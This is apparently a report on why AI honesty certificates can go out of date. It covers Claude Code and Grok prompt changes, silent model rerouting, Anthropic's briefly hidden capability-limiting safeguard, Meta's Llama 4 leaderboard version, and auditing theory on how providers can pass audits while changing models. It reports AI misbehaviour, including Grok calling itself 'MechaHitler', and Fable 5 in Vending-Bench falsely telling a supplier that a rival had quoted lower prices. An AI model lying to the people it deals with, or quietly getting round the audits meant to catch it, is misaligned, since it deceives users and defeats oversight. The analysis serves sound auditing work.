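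Many users suspected that Anthropic was lowering model quality at busy times to save money. The company denied it: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders can't verify this, though the detailed account of three unrelated faults makes it more believable. But the statement covers only deliberate reductions. The third fault depended on batch size, which can vary with the number of simultaneous requests, so quality may have varied with load unintentionally.

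### Claude Code, spring 2026

Users complained about Claude Code for about six weeks in March and April 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Claude Code is a *client*, a program that sends requests to the API with its own settings and instructions, and this time the problems came from changes Anthropic had made to what the client sent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork but not the API itself.

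On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At the high setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April after users complained.

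On 26 March, Anthropic made a second change, this time to how Claude Code handles the model's earlier reasoning, which it normally sends back with each new message. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug made the client clear it on every later turn as well. Claude therefore worked with less and less record of why it had done things, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

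On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and in one of them both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

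Anthropic explained the first of these changes at the time, in a message inside the program, but mentions no such notice for the other two. Its full account appeared on 23 April, four weeks after the reasoning error began. The delay was partly because Anthropic was testing a different program from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made the error hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version, and an outside certifier should use that version too.

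Anthropic says in this account that it never intentionally degrades its models. The lower default deliberately traded some intelligence for speed, so the claim holds only if "models" means what the API serves, not the settings a product uses. A certifier who tested Opus 4.6 through the API with effort fixed at high should have seen no change from any of these events, but a certificate issued for Claude Code in February would have been out of date by 5 March.

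Anthropic was concerned with coding quality and reported nothing about honesty, but the changes could plausibly have affected it. A user who asked Claude why it had made an edit might have got an invented reason, because the real one was no longer in the record. A word limit could lead Claude to leave out that a test had failed, and MASK would not detect this because it ignores omissions. The effect of less reasoning on honesty is harder to guess, but an experiment on switching reasoning off, discussed below, gives some evidence.

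### Grok's instructions, 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on his social network X. In February 2025, users noticed a new line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He did not say how long it had been there. xAI announced no new safeguards, and Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt and object.

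Of the Grok cases, this one bears most clearly on honesty, because the instruction told the model to disregard evidence based on the conclusion it supported. Yet a MASK-style test of that version might have missed the problem. The hidden instruction preceded both the neutral questions and the pressure prompts, so if Grok ignored the same sources each time, its answers would have agreed. To catch this, a certifier has to ask the neutral question without the provider's system prompt, perhaps through the API, and compare the answers.

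The second incident was easier to notice. On 14 May, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and business software. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The behaviour lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

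xAI did not publish the altered text, so it's hard to say how far the change bears on honesty. Grok told Fortune (2025) that its creators had directed it to accept the narrative as real, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence. In a reply quoted in the same article, Grok said that courts and experts attribute the killings to general crime and that it was sceptical of both sides. Answers like this were irrelevant to the question without necessarily being dishonest.

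xAI made three promises afterwards. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch the bot's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update on 7 July at about 11 p.m. Pacific time that had restored discarded instructions. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." A third was to reply like a human and be engaging. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. A certifier who retested at a random time each month would have had about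 a 2% chance of catching the update.

In a letter to members of Congress, obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs said that nobody had altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. She said the fault was in the bot's "integration layer on X" and did not affect other services using the model. If so, a monitor on xAI's API, such as the one Chauvin and colleagues ran that year, could not have detected the fault. The company said it had deleted the instructions and added more testing before releases. It already tested each new model before connecting it to the bot, according to a passage from xAI's own account in the forum thread *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*, but those tests could not cover instructions added later.

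xAI had promised to publish its prompts, but Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines xAI blamed appears nowhere in the published history. He recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. Until a provider does that, a certifier can't treat a published prompt as proof of what the model receives.

An instruction to mirror users matters for honesty because it encourages Grok to agree with whatever they believe, much as MASK's pressure prompts do. xAI also changed the published prompt that month, and those changes are easy to confuse with the fault. Shortly before the incident, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed that line on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*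 (2025). The same prompt included an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", according to Fortune (2025).

That second instruction, like the one in February, affects which evidence the model relies on, though it doesn't dictate a conclusion. The New York Times tested Grok and found, according to The Decoder, that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions. Political slant isn't dishonesty, but one shift concerned a factual matter. After the instruction about political incorrectness, Grok claimed that data since 2016 associated the left with more violent incidents. As in February, an honesty test might have found no contradiction.

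Even with the same weights and prompt, a model that searches the web can answer differently when the web changes. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched online and returned the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked what it thought about a topic, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI responded by changing the system prompt again.

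### What a certificate has to name

Providers' descriptions of these episodes show what they mean by an unchanged model. xAI's letter called the underlying Grok model "unaffected throughout" because its parameters had stayed the same. Anthropic says it aims for Claude to have the same quality on every platform, which is a weaker standard than identical answers. When it repaired the third fault in September 2025, it switched to a different method of choosing tokens and raised the precision of some calculations, for models that customers were already using. It warned that the fix might slightly change which unlikely tokens the model could pick, and that a few customers might want to adjust their settings. The repaired endpoints therefore differed slightly from the ones a certifier would have tested in July, although Anthropic reported no change to the weights.

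A dated model name should be read just as narrowly, as a commitment about the model's version, not everything around it.

| Part of the system | Example of a change | Does a dated model name fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None in these cases | Yes, if the provider keeps its word |
| Servers and sampling code | Claude, August 2025 | No |
| Reasoning setting | Claude Code, March 2026 | No, but API customers can often set it |
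| System prompt | Grok, February, May and July 2025 | No, but API customers can write their own |
| Client | Claude Code's handling of old reasoning | No |
| Search results | Grok 4, July 2025 | No |

The reasoning setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Willison noted at the release of xAI's Grok 4 Fast that it uses the same weights with and without reasoning, and that a parameter in the request switches between the two modes. A certificate that gave only the model's name would not show which mode the certifier had tested.

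An honesty certificate should therefore state the model's dated name, the platform, the full system prompt, the reasoning and sampling settings, any tools such as web search, and the client with its version number. An API customer who sends the same prompt and settings every time avoids several of the ways a certificate can go out of date. Someone who talks to Grok on X has no such control, because xAI chooses the prompt and can replace it within hours. A certificate for that product should expire whenever the prompt changes, but the certifier can enforce this only if xAI reports every change.

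The servers are the one part that neither the certifier nor the customer can specify. If a certifier had tested Sonnet 4 on Bedrock in late August 2025, the results would have looked almost normal, even though up to 16% of requests to Anthropic's own API were being misrouted. Testing on the platform the customer uses, with the questions spread over several days, might reveal such a fault.

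## Requests answered by another model or a weakened one: GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accidentally sent some requests to the wrong servers in 2025, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each deliberately treated some requests differently because they considered the subject or the customer risky. Both used *fallbacks*, rules that send certain requests to another model. For two days in June, Anthropic also weakened some answers as a safeguard without telling the customer.

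OpenAI had already announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI held back full API access at first (Fortune, 2026), so customers mainly used the model through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

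According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers monitored Codex for signs of suspicious activity and routed risky traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable of hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure. It warned that the classifiers might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Customers could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

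On 12 February, a customer who had been using Codex since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. The customer turned on Codex's logs and found the model listed in the reply as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. The customer posted the log on Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026), where a later comment reports that the rerouting came back even after identity verification. The customer doesn't say what the work was about, but rerouting a verified account looks like a mistake.

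OpenAI added notices afterwards. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes the company as planning to tell customers in every version of Codex when it rerouted their requests. The *Cyber Safety* page reports that a test version of the command-line program already showed these notices and that the other versions would follow within days. Until then, customers could find out which model had answered only by checking the logs.

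At the time, OpenAI applied most of these checks to accounts, not single requests, so a flagged customer could get GPT-5.2 even for harmless requests, which made the rerouting easy to confirm. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends sending a trivial test command and reading the model name in the response.

Rerouting by account is a serious problem for a certifier because sending more questions doesn't help. Suppose OpenAI had flagged 1% of accounts. A certifier with one ordinary account would have had a 99% chance of never reaching GPT-5.2, whether it asked 300 questions or 300,000. It would have needed about 300 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one was flagged. That estimate holds only if the certifier's accounts resemble those of real customers, and they probably don't, since they send only honesty questions.

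When OpenAI detects suspicious activity in the API, it can instead suspend access to the model and return the error code cyber_policy. The user in the forum thread quotes this rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* now applies it to the newer models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. The suspension can cover a whole organisation, or a single end user if the organisation gives OpenAI an identifier for each user. OpenAI also checks individual requests from organisations whose data it does not retain, and can return the error partway through an answer.

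As with DeepSeek's redirected requests, a customer who depends on a certificate is better off with an error than a fallback. For its cyber models in the API, OpenAI warns that the model behind an alias can change and "depends on your approved access". Two customers can therefore send the same name and reach different models, so a certificate for one of these aliases should state what access the certifier's account had.

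### Visible fallbacks in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the later 5.1 versions, they are one model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the one on general sale, has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, *distillation* (training another model on Claude's answers) and frontier AI development. According to Anthropic's system card, the cybersecurity check uses a small program that reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

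What happens next depends on how the customer reaches Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer, and the response then records the switch. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back and log the event.

The same questions could therefore give different honesty results in the app and the API. Suppose 10% of a certifier's questions trigger the classifiers, Fable 5 lies on 5% of the others, and Opus 4.8 lies on 4% of the flagged ones. The lie rate in the app is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 4%, or 4.9%. In the API it is 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%, because a blocked request doesn't count as a lie.

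How often the classifiers intervene depends almost entirely on the subject, as the tests in the card show:

| Test of Fable 5 | Subject | How often the safeguards intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Running a simulated vending business | Never |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | General programming tasks | 20.9% of trials |
| Misuse investigations | Attempts to get harmful help | Over half of transcripts |
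| ExploitBench | Exploiting software flaws | 407 of 410 runs |

On ExploitBench, the classifiers intervened after an average of 27 turns. A long conversation can therefore begin with Fable 5 and end with Opus 4.8, and a certifier who asks only single questions would miss the switch.

### Whose honesty the system card measured

Anthropic states which configuration each test used, and nearly all the honesty results are for Mythos 5. Fable 5 appears only in the tests of whether Claude admits to being an AI when a system prompt gives it a human persona.

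| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits to being an AI, original questions | 99% | 99% | Below 99% |
| Admits to being an AI, harder questions | 58% | 59% | 59% |
| Doesn't pretend to have used a missing tool | 87% | Not reported | 95% |
| Doesn't invent missing documents or context | 82% | Not reported | 91% |
| MASK | Lies more than Opus 4.8 | Not reported | Lies less than Mythos 5 |

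In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasons that Fable 5's alignment will be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is the same. This reasoning is sound for requests that don't trigger a classifier. For those that do, the card better describes Fable 5's overall behaviour as "a mixture of the behavior of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8".

The mixture may well be more honest than Mythos 5 alone, since Opus 4.8 did better on the last three tests in the table. If half of a customer's requests fell back to Opus 4.8 and both models performed as they did in the test of missing documents, Fable 5 would score 86.5% instead of 82%. Opus 4.8 also gave fewer wrong answers than Mythos 5 on three of four tests of factual knowledge, though Mythos 5 answered more questions correctly. When requests fall back to a less capable model, the certificate describes the wrong system, but it doesn't necessarily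 overstate how honest the answers are.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with its production classifiers and fallbacks in place, using another model to try to draw out harmful behaviour in about 440 investigations. Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, each tested behind its own classifiers. Anthropic reported only measures of misuse from these tests. Its main audit measures whether a model deceives users unprompted, leaves out important facts or falsely claims to have finished a task, but Anthropic ran that audit on Mythos 5 without the safeguards.

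### How benchmarks counted the fallback model's answers

When Anthropic reports a Fable 5 score on an outside benchmark, it counts answers from Opus 4.8 as Fable 5's. In Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials with a fallback, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on that benchmark, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8.

If Fable 5 had matched Mythos 5's average in 79.1% of trials and Opus 4.8's in the other 20.9%, it would have scored 86.9%. It scored 2.6 points lower. The tasks that trigger the classifiers may be harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it continues another model's half-finished work. Chance could also explain the gap, because Anthropic ran only 445 trials for each of the other two models.

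The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, where Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Anthropic gives no Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, which asks a model to reconstruct a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block such tasks. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, ran its own benchmark, on which Fable 5 scored 72.9%. The card doesn't report how many of those runs fell back.

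The Vending-Bench tests are easier to interpret because, according to Anthropic, no fallback occurred. Andon Labs, an outside evaluator, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending business. It reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had quoted lower prices, and this result clearly describes the underlying model.

Counting the fallback model's answers makes sense for an honesty certificate too, because customers receive them. But the certifier should publish the fallback rate beside the result. A security company that sees a rate of 20.9% on programming tasks can then infer that it will probably get Opus 4.8 even more often.

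### The safeguard customers could not see

The card that Anthropic published on 9 June described the safeguard for frontier AI development differently from the others. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage and credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. The safeguard covered work such as building systems for *pretraining* (the first and largest stage of training a model), connecting many machines to train one model, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model on these requests. Anthropic would instead limit its effectiveness without telling the user, through methods "such as" these three:

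- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the customer can't see.
- A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's activations while it works. If the activations at some point in the calculation are h, the model continues with h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets its strength. Developers choose v to strengthen or weaken a particular tendency.
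- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* is the family of methods that includes LoRA. A provider can load the small trained add-on for some requests and not for others.

None of these methods changes the original weights, so a response could have accurately listed Fable 5 as its model. A monitor that sends only the letter "x" would never have triggered the safeguard.

Whether a weakened answer would have been dishonest depends on the method. If steering made Fable 5 worse at chip design, it might have given bad advice that it took to be good. If it had a hidden instruction to hold back, it might have knowingly given a poor answer. The second case is closer to deception, but MASK would not detect it unless the answer included a false statement. In both cases, customers would have wrongly assumed they were getting the model's full ability, and Anthropic, not the model, would have been responsible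 for that.

Anthropic's main reason was that Claude could help other developers build powerful AI systems faster, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that rule does little to stop the developers most willing to break it. The card's risk assessment adds that if rival developers have less reason to use Fable 5 for their research, a misaligned model has fewer opportunities to undermine that research.

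These arguments support a restriction, but they don't explain why it had to be invisible. WinBuzzer (2026) points out that visible safeguards may be easier to probe. Users who see a request blocked can reword it until it gets through, but they may not realise that a mediocre answer is the result of a safeguard.

Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) felt a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user it won't. According to WinBuzzer, researchers also worried that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations. This matters to a certifier, who would have attributed the weakened answers to the model. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to hold back research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

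Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, so his objection would apply equally to a visible block. In a post quoted in a later Fortune article (2026), he proposed that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI work and let everyone else do so.

Some coverage confused the details. The later Fortune article reported that Fable 5 would silently default to a less capable model, although the original card ruled out switching models in these cases. WinBuzzer described the safeguard as a defence against distillation, but the card's distillation safeguard was separate and visible to users.

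### The reversal and the revised card

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, a day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," it told WIRED, as quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Requests about frontier AI development would now trigger a visible fallback, as requests on other restricted subjects did. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

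Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. In the changelog, it acknowledges that an earlier version of the card described a different safeguard, and lists the passages it changed. One change removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard in place.

The revised card still briefly describes the old safeguard in its section on the model's welfare, calling it a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress, but the version Anthropic released did not increase the signs of distress. This account confirms that the safeguard was in use at launch. It does not name the three methods or repeat the estimate of how many requests they would affect, so readers have to get both from quotations of the first version. A certifier who relies on a system card should therefore keep a dated copy.

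### How many requests an auditor would need

Anthropic estimated that the original safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If an auditor sent requests that were a random sample of what customers send, the number needed for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request would be

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0003) ≈ 9,984

or about 10,000. A test of 300 requests would have only about a 9% chance of including one.

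Even that is optimistic, because an auditor can't sample customers' traffic. Honesty questions about poverty rates or drug trials would never trigger a safeguard aimed at chip design, no matter how many the auditor sent. An auditor who did trigger it would see a poor answer and couldn't distinguish it from the model's normal mistakes.

Asking directly about the restricted subjects would be much more efficient. Suppose the safeguard cut Fable 5's success rate on chip design tasks from 80% to 60%. An auditor with an unaltered copy for comparison could try about 80 tasks on each version and have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But the general public had no unaltered copy, so poor results could also mean that Fable 5 was bad at chip design. The tests for partial substitution have the same problem.

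Even if every answer affected by the safeguard had been dishonest, the overall rate of dishonest answers would have risen by at most 0.03 percentage points, so a certified bound of 1% would have become 1.03%. But the harm would have fallen on a few customers, because Anthropic expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations had sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). Large AI developers probably send far more than the average customer, so the true share may have been much lower, but an overall rate would still have been of little use to them.

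Anthropic itself disclosed the safeguard on the day of release, limited it to a narrow subject and withdrew it within about two days. None of the critics quoted here points to an answer that the safeguard spoiled. It would be unfair to conclude from this case that providers routinely weaken their models in secret.

The more worrying fact for certifiers is that outsiders learned of the safeguard by reading a 319-page document, not by testing the model. If Anthropic had left the passage out, tests would have been very unlikely to reveal the safeguard. A certifier should therefore ask the provider for a signed list of every rule that changes how the system treats a request because of its subject or sender. A provider could still lie, but leaving a rule off the list would then be a false statement. The list would also cover rules that give evaluators special treatment.

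Some users have since claimed that Claude Code switches them to weaker models without notice, but these claims remain unverified. Slow or poor answers are weak evidence, because the changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 also made its answers worse without switching the model. The Codex customer had much stronger evidence, a log showing the older model's name in OpenAI's own response. Such a log could not have exposed the original Fable 5 safeguard, because the model name in it would have been correct.

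## A tested version the public did not get: Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick using the LMArena score of a different version that Meta never released.

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks chatbots by asking visitors to compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating called an Elo score. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April, gives a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. Two bullet points later, Meta invites readers to download Maverick without mentioning that the download is a different version.

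The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the downloadable version noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on the leaderboard. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that the difference remained even when other hosts used the system prompt Meta recommended.

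LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers, and added the released version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customized to appeal to human voters. The released version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A user's post reproduced in that article ranks it 32nd.

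Meta had some defence, because the leaderboard listed the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a statement reproduced by AINews, that the model was a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". But a reader who knew that the tested model was experimental still had no reason to expect the downloadable model to behave so differently.

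An honesty certificate for the experimental version would have been useless to the public from the first day. Nobody involved reported measuring honesty, so the two versions may have been equally honest. But training a model to please voters could plausibly lead it to flatter people, as GPT-4o did later that month.

### LMArena's rules before and after

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier set of rules, let developers test several variants of an unreleased model anonymously and see the results privately. The study "The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, according to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances, study claims*. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that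 it had always published results only for publicly available models. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the leaderboard's inclusion of the experimental Maverick, which the public did not get.

Private trials would be a serious problem for an honesty certificate. A model that lies in 1% of its answers has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without lying. If a provider submitted 27 such variants and their results were independent, there would be a 74% chance that at least one would finish without a lie. A certifier should therefore publish the result for every version it tests, or retest the chosen version on new questions.

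The rules are now stricter. By September 2025, LMArena listed only generally available models (LMArena, 2025). Its policy, updated in April 2026, allows a preliminary score for an unreleased model if the developer confirms in writing that it will release an identical one (Arena, 2026). If the developer doesn't release the model within two weeks, or the released version differs, Arena removes the score until it can retest the model. The developer must also give Arena access for at least 30 days.

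LMArena can check this promise more easily for open-weight models. Because Meta had published Maverick's weights, other companies could host the model, and LMArena could rank it without relying on Meta to supply the right version. With a closed model, only the developer can run the weights, so outsiders could only compare the public endpoint's answers with those stored from the test.

### Models that agree with every recorded answer

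A developer could also release the tested version and replace it later. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked whether an audit can stay accurate after such a change. They consider a company, such as a lender, whose model answers yes or no about each applicant. A regulator wants to measure *demographic parity*, the difference between two groups' approval rates. After the audit, the company may switch to any model that gives the same answers to the questions the regulator asked. (If those answers changed, the regulator could find out by asking again.)

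Suppose H is the set of all models the company might use, h is the model it used during the audit, and S is the set of questions the regulator asked. The models that the company could switch to are

V(h, S) = {h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S}

Yan and Zhang call this set the *version space*. They call an audit *manipulation-proof* to within ε if its estimate is within ε of the true value for every model in the set. An audit can meet this standard only if the highest and lowest values in the set differ by at most 2ε. The auditor can then report the midpoint.

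The same reasoning applies to a rate of lying. Imagine a test with four questions, each of which puts more pressure on the model to lie than the one before. The certifier somehow knows that the model lies whenever the pressure exceeds a certain level, and never below it. That leaves five possible models:

| Model | Lies on question 1? | Question 2? | Question 3? | Question 4? | Rate of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
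| A | No | No | No | No | 0% |
| B | No | No | No | Yes | 25% |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 75% |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The certifier asks question 2 and gets an honest answer, which rules out D and E. An honest answer to question 3 then rules out C. The certifier can report a rate of 12.5% and be wrong by at most 12.5 percentage points, even if the provider later switches between A and B.

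If the certifier knew nothing about the pattern, it would have to consider all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no". It could infer nothing about questions 1 and 4 from the same two honest answers, so the provider could switch to a model that lies on both, and the rate of lying could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

### How many questions a lasting guarantee needs

Yan and Zhang calculate the number of questions by treating the audit as a game against an opponent who always gives the least helpful answer:

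- Cost(V) = 0 if the values in V differ by at most 2ε
- Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ maxᵧ Cost(V after answer y to question x) otherwise

At each step, the auditor chooses the question x that leaves the least work after the worst answer y. Yan and Zhang prove that this takes at most Cost(H) questions, and that no method can guarantee an error of at most ε with fewer, unless it chooses questions at random and accepts some chance of failure. In the example, with an allowed error of 12.5 points, Cost(H) is two questions for the five models in the table and three for all 16 combinations.

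The gap widens quickly in larger tests. With 10,000 questions and an allowed error of 5 points, four questions would be enough if the model lied only above a certain level of pressure. If it could lie in any pattern, the certifier would have to ask 9,000, because every unasked question could later become a lie. A random sample of about 400 would be enough to estimate only the current rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Yan and Zhang give a similar example, in which a fixed number of random questions is enough to measure the current model, but the number needed for a lasting guarantee grows with the population.

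Their method also has a practical drawback, because under standard assumptions in computer science, even approximating the cost takes too long for large sets of models. They therefore offer a faster randomized method that may need more questions.

### Why flexible models defeat the guarantee

A lasting guarantee with few questions depends on knowing that the provider's models can't behave in arbitrary ways. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied what happens when they can. If a model can produce any pattern of answers, one answer says nothing about the next, so no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. The range of demographic parity values still open to the company is then

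2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited)

Demographic parity runs from −1 to 1, so the widest possible range is 2. An auditor who checks 10% of each group reduces that range only to 1.8.

Real models can't produce every pattern, but many can fit any answers on a limited set of cases and still perform well elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues prove that choosing questions carefully is no better than random sampling for these models either. In their tests of four types of model, from linear models to boosted decision trees, on three datasets, the types that were better at fitting arbitrary answers left more room for manipulation after an audit. The models were small and made yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, so the experiments don't directly measure the problem for language models.

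Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company with a fully flexible model can always get away with. If it could widen the gap between two groups by changing N decisions, and the auditor can check only B people, the company can increase the gap by at least

(N − B) / (size of the larger group)

In their example, a company approves four of six people in one group and two of six in the other, so the gap in approval rates is 1/3. The company could widen the gap by approving the two rejected people in the first group or rejecting the two approved people in the second, so N is 4. If the auditor can check only two people, the company can still add at least 2/6 to the gap, doubling it to 2/3, without changing any audited decision. Verma and colleagues found smaller increases with real classifiers than the theory allows, because those models were not fully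 flexible.

This is a serious concern for honesty certificates because a large language model is flexible enough to answer some questions honestly and lie on others. Suppose a certifier draws 300 questions from a pool of 10,000 and finds no lies. In principle, the provider could then switch to a model that gives the same answers to those 300 and lies on the other 9,700, or 97% of the pool. The wording wouldn't need to match, since the certifier expects it to vary. Recorded answers alone therefore can't ensure that the provider keeps using an honest model.

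An ordinary update is unlikely to look like this. A developer who wants a better programming model has no reason to preserve its answers to 300 honesty questions, and if the update made the model lie more often in general, those questions might well reveal it. The theorems describe a provider who is trying to deceive the certifier, or who has trained the model on the certifier's questions without fixing the underlying problem.

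### Fresh questions and the risk of exposure

The certifier can respond by asking different questions next time. Suppose the new model repeats all the recorded answers but lies on 5% of the pool. A fresh random sample of 300 questions would include about 15 lies, well above the five needed to report a change after a clean first test. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern what one finished audit guarantees about later models, because a new sample measures the model in use on the day of the new test.

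This works only if the questions are unpredictable. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider a company that changes its answers during the audit. They show that if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always choose answers that look both fair and genuine. An auditor should therefore keep its reference data private. They add that a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it receives all the questions at once rather than one by one.

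A provider may need to falsify very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that a company can hide an excess gap of one percentage point in a balanced audit of 400 people by changing two answers. They suggest including check questions, whose genuine answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. If the provider alters m of n answers, the chance that at least one of k check questions exposes it is

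1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check question. Take an honesty test of 300 questions that includes 50 check questions, none of which the provider recognises. A provider that lies in 10% of its answers has to alter about 30 of them to look honest, and the auditor will almost certainly catch it. If it lies in only 1%, it has to alter about three, and the chance of exposure falls to 39%. With a language model, the auditor would also have to allow for answers that vary by chance.

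Godinot and colleagues propose asking the provider a much larger set of questions and using encryption to hide which answers the auditor reads, so that a cheating provider has to alter more of them. Their analysis covers yes-or-no decisions, and the provider must agree to take part.

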